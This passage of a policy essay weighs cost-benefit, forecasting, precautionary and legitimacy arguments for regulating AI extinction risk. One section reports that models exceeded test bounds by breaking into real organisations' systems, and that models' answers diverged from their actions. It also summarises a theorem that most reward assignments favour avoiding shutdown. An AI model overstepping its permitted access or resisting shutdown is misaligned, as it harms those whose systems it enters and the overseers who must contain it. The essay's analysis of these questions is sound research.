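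Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they suppose that the package would cut the risk of one over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate as follows:

- With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. The package therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
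- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years, a discount rate of 7 percent a year reduces its value to $646 billion.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share alone is worth $517 billion, and the package would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test. With a value of $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is about 20 times the cost.

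Most of this money is unrelated to AI. The itemised costs come to about $320 billion, including roughly $176 billion for pandemic programmes and $122 billion for a network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. On the same cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000. But it would fund research, and the package places no restrictions on companies.

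Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists would lose little by settling for this method. The measures that do most against existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and further measures would partly duplicate them. Suppose one measure halves the chance of an outbreak, and another halves the chance that an outbreak ends civilisation. If the risk of an outbreak ending civilisation starts at 1 percent, the first measure adopted removes half a percentage point, and the second removes only a quarter of a point. Longtermists could also persuade their fellow citizens to pay to protect future generations. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges for the survivors of a catastrophe.

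This argument works as long as the most effective measures are fairly cheap, which may be true of research funding. If the only good protection against AI were a long worldwide moratorium, the moratorium could fail an ordinary cost-benefit test and still be the policy longtermists want most.

### What Jones's model adds

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) looks at AI alone. He starts with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones does not want to rely on the comparison, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount.

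Jones's second, simpler calculation assumes that a life is worth $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US income per head, about $85,000. For a risk that might materialise once in the next two decades, Jones suggests that investing about 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the investment is.

To bring in effectiveness, Jones models a typical person who divides income between consumption and making AI safer. The danger comes once, at the end of a ten-year period, and spending x reduces its probability to

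δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 percent and half of it is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

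In the model, the best amount for the country to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3 percent if the risk is only 0.5 percent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

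These yearly figures seem inconsistent with the model's inputs. In the baseline case, Jones values removing all of the removable risk at about 60 percent of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years adds up to nearly 1.6 years of GDP, more than twice what the result could be worth. The model appears to weigh ten years of spending against only one year of lost consumption. Without that mismatch, spending a year's GDP would buy a benefit worth about 0.3 of a year's GDP, and the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero. If the risk were 5 percent, about the median in the expert survey Jones cites, large spending would again be worthwhile. This problem doesn't affect the $100,000 figure, which measures only what removing the risk would be worth.

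Even with that correction, the model would cover only spending on safety. It leaves out the cost of slowing AI down, because it assumes that income from AI grows at the same rate however much people spend on safety. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that $100 billion is easy to justify, but still asks which strategies would work and whether slowing down is one of them.

### A break-even calculation

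Nobody has to know how large the risk is to work out how much a measure must reduce it. Suppose that a measure costs the United States $300 billion, roughly 1 percent of a year's GDP. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans come to $3.3 quadrillion, and

$300 billion ÷ $3.3 quadrillion ≈ 1/11,000

The measure is therefore worth its cost if it cuts the probability of extinction by about 1 in 11,000, or 0.009 percentage points. Nobody could pay $3.3 quadrillion, which is more than 100 times US GDP, but agencies designed the method for small reductions in each person's risk, like this one.

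Less generous assumptions raise the required cut:

| Assumptions about a $300 billion measure | Cut in risk needed |
|---|---|
| Everyone would die; the benefit comes at once | 1 in 11,000 |
| The catastrophe would kill 5 billion of 9 billion people | 1 in 6,100 |
| The benefit comes after ten years, discounted at 7 percent | 1 in 5,600 |
| The last two together | 1 in 3,100 |
| The last two together, at $7 million per life | 1 in 2,200 |

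For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent, the measure is worth its cost if they believe it would remove about a hundredth of that risk, or a twentieth on the harshest assumptions in the table. Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 should reject the measure even if it would remove the risk completely. Large stakes therefore don't justify the measure to a person who thinks the danger is tiny, and whether anyone can trust such estimates is a separate problem. But for a person who thinks the risk is at least 1 percent, $300 billion is a small price for a measure that works, even without longtermism or any concern for people outside the United States.

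### From spending money to stopping a company

These calculations mostly concern public spending, whereas an overriding measure takes a decision away from a company. Suppose that a year's delay would cost one developer $300 billion and cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 5,000. The delay would easily pass the simple break-even test, and by the same margin whether the government ordered the developer to wait or paid it $300 billion to do so. The calculation shows that the delay is worth the cost, but not who should pay or whether the government may force the developer to wait.

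It also assumes the cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley support their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit what is known about this one. They suggest that the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be, so Jones varies it in his simulations from no effect to almost complete effectiveness.

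*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much this gap matters for measures that slow AI down. In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months. Gan takes the numbers from judgments by the AI Futures Project, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development runs at full speed for 18 months.

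One way to keep both promises is for the developer to put all its computing power into safety research first, then develop AI along the original path. Because computing power keeps growing, that development will take a smaller share of it, leaving the rest for more safety research. Gan finds that this can work even if safety research is somewhat less productive than the AI Futures Project's judgments imply. At the lowest productivity at which it works, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, while customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. At the productivity the judgments imply, the version of the policy with the smallest loss to customers needs only 7.5 months of safety research before development resumes, and customers lose 4.1 percent. But if productivity is actually below 57 percent of that level, no policy can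 keep both promises.

The pause could be very worthwhile or a waste of time, depending on what researchers achieve during it. Gan also leaves rivals out of the model, except as the reason for limiting the pause to 12 months. If a rival ignored the pause, the benefit could be much smaller.

### What people lose by waiting

A rule that prevents a disaster reduces the company's revenue, and it may also prevent or delay a cure for cancer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. In one version of the model, AI raises economic growth from 2 percent to 10 percent a year, but there is first a one-time risk that it kills everyone. The table gives the highest risk at which using AI is still better than never using it. The higher the number in the first column, the faster extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

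| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | Unlimited consumption | 10 percent growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If people value extra consumption less and less as they get richer, even unlimited wealth is not worth much risk of extinction. They need more years to enjoy what they have. People would accept more risk for longer lives because extinction would also take away years of life. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people would accept a risk of more than 25 percent for that.

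Giving more weight to the future, as longtermists do, can favour either caution or risk-taking. Jones finds that if AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the future counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because all later generations would live longer too.

Other economists accept much less risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, suppose that AI would raise growth to 30 percent a year, and still find it worth developing only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. Neither their risk aversion of 1.5, which is between Jones's first two values, nor their higher growth rate explains why their limit is so much stricter than his. When careful models produce such different thresholds, a government should not base a decision on any one of them.

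Both papers ask whether to develop AI at all, which is the right comparison for a permanent ban. Most proposed measures would only delay it, and then the cost is what people lose in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case that this cost is high. In 2003 he had shown that very long delays could be worthwhile if all future people count and the delay lowers existential risk. In the new paper he deliberately considers only people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might live another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. Launching it at once would then lengthen the average life as long as

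(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That allows a risk of up to 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

The formula treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies much like the certain death of 97 percent of people. Few would accept those deaths in exchange for very long lives for the rest. Jones makes a similar assumption and says many people would reject it. The formula also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk, the best delay is usually a few years at most.

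Even that may be too short, because in his basic timing model 2.5 percent of people die each year until superintelligence arrives. That rate fits an average of 40 remaining years of life, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months with the higher death rate and about eleven years with the lower one. The true answer would be somewhat less than eleven years, since the death rate rises as today's population ages.

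Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days. By Bostrom's figure for daily deaths, about 21 million people would die in that time. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, the waiting period would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 370 to save more lives than it loses. That is roughly 30 times the cut that a $300 billion measure needs to break even. If superintelligence would have saved only a tenth of those people, a cut of 1 in 3,700 would be enough.

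The smaller number is more plausible for the first few months, since new medicines need trials and then have to reach patients. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also expects slow benefits across the economy. He argues that growth speeds up only after AI has automated the vast majority of the tasks that hold the economy back, but that a single weak point may be enough for someone to do great damage. If he is right, the dangers could arrive well before most of the gains, and a short early delay would do less harm than Bostrom's figures imply. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended Jones's earlier model to include pauses and found, after correcting an error in the code, that pausing is sometimes the best choice.

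Bostrom does not oppose every pause. He thinks a short one would do most good after researchers have built a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before anyone deploys it widely, because they could then test the actual system. He would rather the leading developer use its lead to pause voluntarily than have a government impose a moratorium, which might last too long or push the work into military programmes. He adds that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

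How much people lose by waiting also depends on which activity a rule stops. California's SB 27, for example, would leave existing models on sale, whereas a rule that took them off the market would immediately deprive patients and businesses of the benefits that AI already provides.

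## Can governments act on risk estimates that experts dispute?

Some informed people put the risk of extinction at 1 percent and others put it at 1 in 100,000, and the break-even calculation leads them to opposite conclusions. A government that relies on premise 2, that the probability is not negligible, needs either an estimate it can defend or a good reason to act without one.

### The case against extinction forecasts

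Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they went through the ways a forecaster might justify a number to a sceptic and concluded that none works for AI.

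Past experience is the most common justification for a risk estimate. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can learn from these whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

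A forecaster without a reference class might still have a tested theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. AI risk depends on technical progress and how governments respond, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

That leaves the forecaster's judgment, which others might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record could not reveal a habit of overstating rare events. In their example, forecaster F always states the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G gives 1 percent even to an event with a true chance of one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They ask how many forecasts it would take to be 95 percent sure that F outscores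 G.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave probability q to what actually happened scores log q. Let ε be G's floor, here 0.01.

- F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which are a share ε of all events.
- On those events, G's expected score is worse by an amount proportional to ε. Across all events, the gap is therefore proportional to ε².
- Luck moves the scores much more than this. Over N forecasts, its effect on the average score shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.
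- The gap becomes visible only when 1/√N is smaller than ε², so N has to be around 1/ε⁴.

With a floor of 1 percent, that is about a hundred million forecasts. The Brier score, which is based on squared errors, would need about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

These numbers are so large partly because F and G predict different events. If they predicted the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. Looking only at G's lowest forecasts would require even fewer. If G gave 1 percent to 300 independent events that each had a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none would happen, but if G were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5 percent. It is therefore possible in principle to detect G's error, but doing so would take 300 questions with known answers that resemble AI extinction closely enough for G's record on them to be relevant, and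 there are no such questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends much more on the lack of a reference class than on the need for a hundred million forecasts.

They also suspect that most of the errors are overestimates. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. Selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's median estimate of the risk was between 40 and 60 percent. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

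Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is less convincing. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an unsure forecaster will report the high end of their range. But someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2 percent or one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1 percent. The average is also the right number to multiply by the loss in premise 5.

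### What forecasters have predicted

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the most elaborate attempt to forecast extinction, ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars) tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert ended with a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 percent and 2.13 percent.

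Few participants changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023, in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics looked for the sources of their disagreement. Much of it came from broader differences in worldview.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and experts 24.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance.

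That is a reason to trust the superforecasters less about how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't settle the question of extinction. Over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about AI than people who did badly.

The institute put a similar question to a new panel in May and June 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave these probabilities that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years:

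| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at almost everything | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also forecast smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster 70 percent. Experts and superforecasters had differed by a factor of eight on extinction in 2022, but they nearly agreed about disasters on this scale. The FRONTIER Act sets a similar threshold for deaths and a lower one for damage, so the dispute about extinction matters much less for that bill. However, the panel also counted events that the bill would not cover, such as failures of military AI.

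Different thresholds for catastrophe also explain some of the most alarming headlines. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the study counted as a catastrophe more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The estimates of 1 percent or less in the table use a much higher threshold, the death of 10 percent of humanity, or about 800 million people.

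The form of a question can matter even more. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a survey in which college graduates gave a median 2 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers then showed people from the same group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to give the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that framing also changes experts' answers substantially. Experts might still be steadier than the public.

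### When the disagreement matters

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asked by how much. She also argued that probabilities are useful because people can watch them change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34 percent. By 11 February, when some newspapers were still predicting no invasion, the forecasters had raised it to 70 percent. Russia invaded on 24 February. Forecasts about 2100, however, can't be checked within months as this one was.

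Hickman's more useful suggestion for AI is that people should say in advance what would change their minds. Probability theory limits how much an event can raise someone's estimate of the chance of extinction. If they gave the event a 1 percent chance and it happens, their estimate can rise at most a hundredfold. If they gave it an 80 percent chance, their estimate can rise by at most a quarter.

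One reader of the original essay pointed out that the uncertainty that keeps anyone from showing that the risk is 10 percent also keeps anyone from showing that it is one in a million, so a policy should hold up whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, but that is a claim about legitimate government and doesn't make the danger any smaller.

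How much the dispute matters depends on the measure. A $300 billion measure breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.009 percentage points. That is about one 330th of the AI experts' median estimate in 2022 and one 40th of the superforecasters', so both groups should accept the measure if it would remove a fortieth of the danger. The 60-day waiting period is a harder case because it might have to cut the risk by as much as 0.27 percentage points. That is 9 percent of the danger by the experts' median but 71 percent by the superforecasters', and few rules could remove that much. A quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero, and by their estimates neither measure is worthwhile.

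These forecasts are also hard to use as p₀, the probability of catastrophe without the measure, because anyone predicting what will happen by 2100 has to guess what governments will do. Some of the 2026 panel's forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Their estimates are low partly because they expect regulation, so a government can't cite those estimates as a reason not to regulate. Other forecasters may give high estimates because they expect governments to do nothing. A government needs two forecasts, one with the measure and one without it, and almost nobody has published both.

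### Would an AI seek power?

Since the forecasts rest on judgment, a government could look at the reasoning behind them instead. One of the most common arguments for extinction is that an advanced AI would seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six steps:

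1. Building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

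The number of steps in this argument helps explain why estimates differ so much. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at 26 percent, while someone who gives each step 40 percent ends up at 0.4 percent. As titotal points out, errors in the individual steps compound, and a forecaster can also go wrong by treating connected steps as independent.

Thorstad focuses on the idea behind the third and fourth steps. He accepts that power would help an AI achieve many goals, but says this doesn't mean the AI would pursue power by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support a conclusion about extinction, the argument has to show that many AI agents would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it.

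In a 2021 paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something close to this mathematically. They modelled an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. They proved that if the rewards are shuffled among the states, moving towards the states that leave more options open is better for at least half of the shuffles. A switched-off agent has no options left, so most reward assignments favour avoiding shutdown.

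Thorstad argues that this does not show that AI would cause a catastrophe. An agent can avoid shutdown without taking power from humanity. The result also depends on how the model is set up. If the designers replaced the off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent could never leave, in which it only counted sheep, the same theorem would imply that most agents should go there. An intelligent agent would presumably recognise this as another way of being off, but then counting states would no longer predict its behaviour.

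His last and most important objection is that we can learn little from shuffling rewards about an agent whose values came from training. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a street crossing than to help her, but that does not make a decent person likely to harm her. If training reliably gives AI systems decent values, the number of bad values they might have had is irrelevant.

People disagree about whether training does this reliably. Thorstad's evidence includes a conversation in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model understood the problem, but a model can answer such a question correctly and still act differently while carrying out a task.

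Thorstad has shown that two leading arguments that AI will seek power have large gaps, but he does not claim to have shown that it won't. His objections also do not apply to misuse, because a model can help a terrorist make a pathogen without seeking power. A government that accepts his criticism should lower its estimate of the risk of loss of control and ask for a better argument before it adopts a measure that only that risk could justify.

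### What tests and incidents show

There is more evidence now than when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, some of it from measurements of what AI can do. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling in less than four months for mostly software-related tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original estimate took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR has had to build longer ones to keep up with the models.

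Measurements like this are relevant to Carlsmith's first step, that powerful agents will become possible. They also count against low estimates of extinction risk that were based on expecting AI to improve slowly. They are less informative about AI in general. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained their models intensively. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's results as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the white-collar workforce, although METR measures software work. The length of the tasks a model can complete also doesn't show whether it would turn against people.

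The incidents of 2026 are more relevant to that question. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in one of its tests. When the institute later asked the model about such an attack in a separate conversation, the model often described the attack as harmful. This gap between a model's answers and its actions weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o.

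These incidents show that current models sometimes do serious harm that nobody asked for, and that experienced testers can fail to contain them. The incidents support the third of Carlsmith's steps, because the developers had tried to train their models not to behave this way. They support the fourth step only weakly, because a reckless model that goes too far in a hacking exercise is dangerous but is not trying to gain power over its developers. Anthropic concluded that its models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly, and it found no attempt at concealment in the break-ins it reviewed in September.

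The incidents provide almost no evidence about the fifth step. No model kept what it had gained after people intervened, and none came close to being able to kill millions. This is somewhat less reassuring than it sounds, because the public only hears about incidents that somebody noticed.

People can agree on every fact about the incidents and still disagree about the risk of extinction, because how far the incidents should change their estimates depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who was almost sure that models would break out of tests by 2026 learned little when they did. If someone had instead given it a 5 percent chance, they could raise their estimate of extinction up to twentyfold, but an estimate of one in a million would still rise to only one in 50,000.

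The incidents are much stronger evidence of the risk of smaller catastrophes. A model that breaks into the systems of a hospital or power company could kill 50 people without seeking power or escaping control for long. A government worried about harm on that scale can point to what models have already done, and has to extrapolate much less than one worried about extinction.

### Acting before the danger is proved

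The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments must not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

In its weak form, the precautionary principle permits governments to act without waiting for proof, but doesn't require them to. They must still decide whether a measure is sensible. Trade law already gives governments some of this freedom. In a dispute over hormones in meat, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted that a responsible government may act in good faith on a minority opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. If the same standard applied to AI, disagreement among experts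 would not alone prevent a government from siding with the worried ones.

In its strong form, the principle shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to carry out the dangerous activity. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, for example, says that activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential harm. The MONITOR Act's licensing regime would work similarly, although what a developer would have to show depends on the standards the regulator sets.

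Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states, rather than merely permitting them, to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They say that precaution began in environmental law but has become a general principle as it spread to public health, chemicals and biotechnology. They think the warnings of many AI experts are enough to trigger it. In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea held that states must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Druzin and colleagues also connect precaution to the human right to life, so that human rights courts could hear claims against states that fail to act.

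Several parts of this argument are disputable. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet recognised precaution as a general principle, and some lawyers still think it covers only the environment. Druzin and colleagues themselves say that the reversed burden of proof lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to read it into a treaty in 2010. Even if states have a duty to do something about the risk, they could probably meet it with audits and incident reports, so the duty gives them little help in choosing between those measures and a moratorium.

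### Sunstein's version for catastrophes

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is one of the best-known critics of the strong form of the precautionary principle. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he wrote that its most serious problem is that it "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". If regulators must avoid any decision that might do serious harm, they can't approve a new drug, because it could have terrible side effects, and they can't ban it either, because patients could die without it. The same applies to AI if it could both end humanity and cure cancer.

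In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) nevertheless gives three reasons why governments should take extra care over the worst dangers. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Risk, where one can assign probabilities, also differs from uncertainty, where one cannot.

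He applies the distinction to AI in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), whose title refers to the economist Frank Knight. If everyone agrees that a probability is somewhere between 1 and 5 percent, a regulator can check whether a measure would be worthwhile at both ends without knowing the exact figure. This is how the $300 billion measure could satisfy both the AI experts and the superforecasters. But if the range goes from one in a billion to 50 percent, a measure will be worthwhile at the high end but not at the low end.

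For cases like that, Sunstein considers a rule called maximin, under which one compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option with the least bad one. Critics say that it is absurdly cautious. A person who followed it everywhere would never cross a road. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes that people know the probabilities, and that maximin can be reasonable when they really do not. Sunstein thinks it makes most sense under three conditions:

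- The worst outcome of one option is much worse than the worst outcome of the other.
- The possible gains from the two options are not hugely different.
- Avoiding the worst outcome does not itself cause very large losses.

Compulsory audits of frontier models meet these conditions fairly well. They may prevent a disaster, they delay the benefits of AI only slightly, and they cost little compared with what the companies earn. A permanent ban on advanced AI fails the second and third conditions, since Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Pre-release approval and pacing rules fall in between, depending on how much delay they cause.

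Druzin and colleagues cite an earlier statement of Sunstein's view, his Anti-Catastrophe Principle, and conclude that it would justify regulating AI's existential risk without conclusive evidence. That conclusion is right for measures that impose small losses on people, but when the losses would be large, Sunstein's conditions still require regulators to consider them.

Sunstein also warns that there may be many dangers with an unknown probability. A society that spent as much as it could on eliminating one of them might have nothing left for the others, or for ordinary dangers it knows to be likely. Anyone who wants to apply maximin to AI therefore has to explain why AI should come before engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Even so, Sunstein's position is fairly close to that of the advocates of regulation. He considers strong protective measures reasonable where a catastrophe is possible,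 its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise, and he lists AI among the examples.

### When restriction has a worst case too

Another limit of Sunstein's analysis is that precautions can create uncertain dangers of their own. If the United States restricts its AI companies, a less careful state might build the most powerful systems first. The worst outcome is extinction with or without the restriction, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. The government again has to judge which is more likely to end in disaster.

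Some invented figures show how that comparison could turn out. Suppose the risk of extinction is 2 percent if American companies lead and 4 percent if a rival state does, and that the rival has a 20 percent chance of leading. The overall risk is 2.4 percent. A restriction that halves the risk under American leadership to 1 percent, but raises the rival's chance of leading to 60 percent, brings the overall risk to 2.8 percent. If the rival's chance rises only to 30 percent, the overall risk falls to 1.9 percent. The restriction lowers the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of leading stays below about 47 percent.

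So the racing objection does not rule out every restriction. Its strength depends on how much ground the country would lose and whether the rival would be less careful. It also relies on a disputed forecast, and people who make it should provide the same kind of evidence as people who predict extinction.

Restriction could also concentrate power. If only a few licensed companies or a government may use the strongest models, whoever controls them could gain a lasting advantage. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, because it would destroy humanity's potential. But unrestricted progress may also threaten democracy. If AI advances rapidly, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian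 by 2040. Forecasters who expected more such cases pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. A pacing rule might slow the spread of these tools, but giving one agency sole access to the best models might make the danger worse.

When both choices have a terrible worst case, it helps to ask which mistake people could undo. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This is a strong argument for waiting to release open-weight models, because a company can publish the weights later but cannot undo their publication.

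The argument is weaker for a halt to training, because a country that falls behind may not be able to catch up. It is strongest for measures that keep the choice open without giving up much of the lead. For instance, a developer that had to wait six months before publishing a model's weights could still sell access to the model and train the next one in the meantime.

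## Who has the right to decide?

Making a developer wait six months before it publishes a model's weights may be sensible, but somebody needs the authority to impose the wait. This requirement is premise 6, and no estimate of risk can satisfy it. Critics of the argument say that a state has no right to restrict people because of a danger that many of them reasonably doubt. Supporters answer that the rest of humanity never consented to being put in danger.

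### Reasons that people can accept

Public justification requires the state to justify coercion with reasons that the reasonable people subject to it can accept. The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known version in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He thought free people will always disagree about religion and morality, even when honest and careful, because the evidence is hard to weigh and their experiences differ. In his view, a state that makes people live by a creed they don't share wrongs them, even if the creed is true. On the most important political questions, Rawls wanted citizens and officials to argue from shared values, common sense, and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial".

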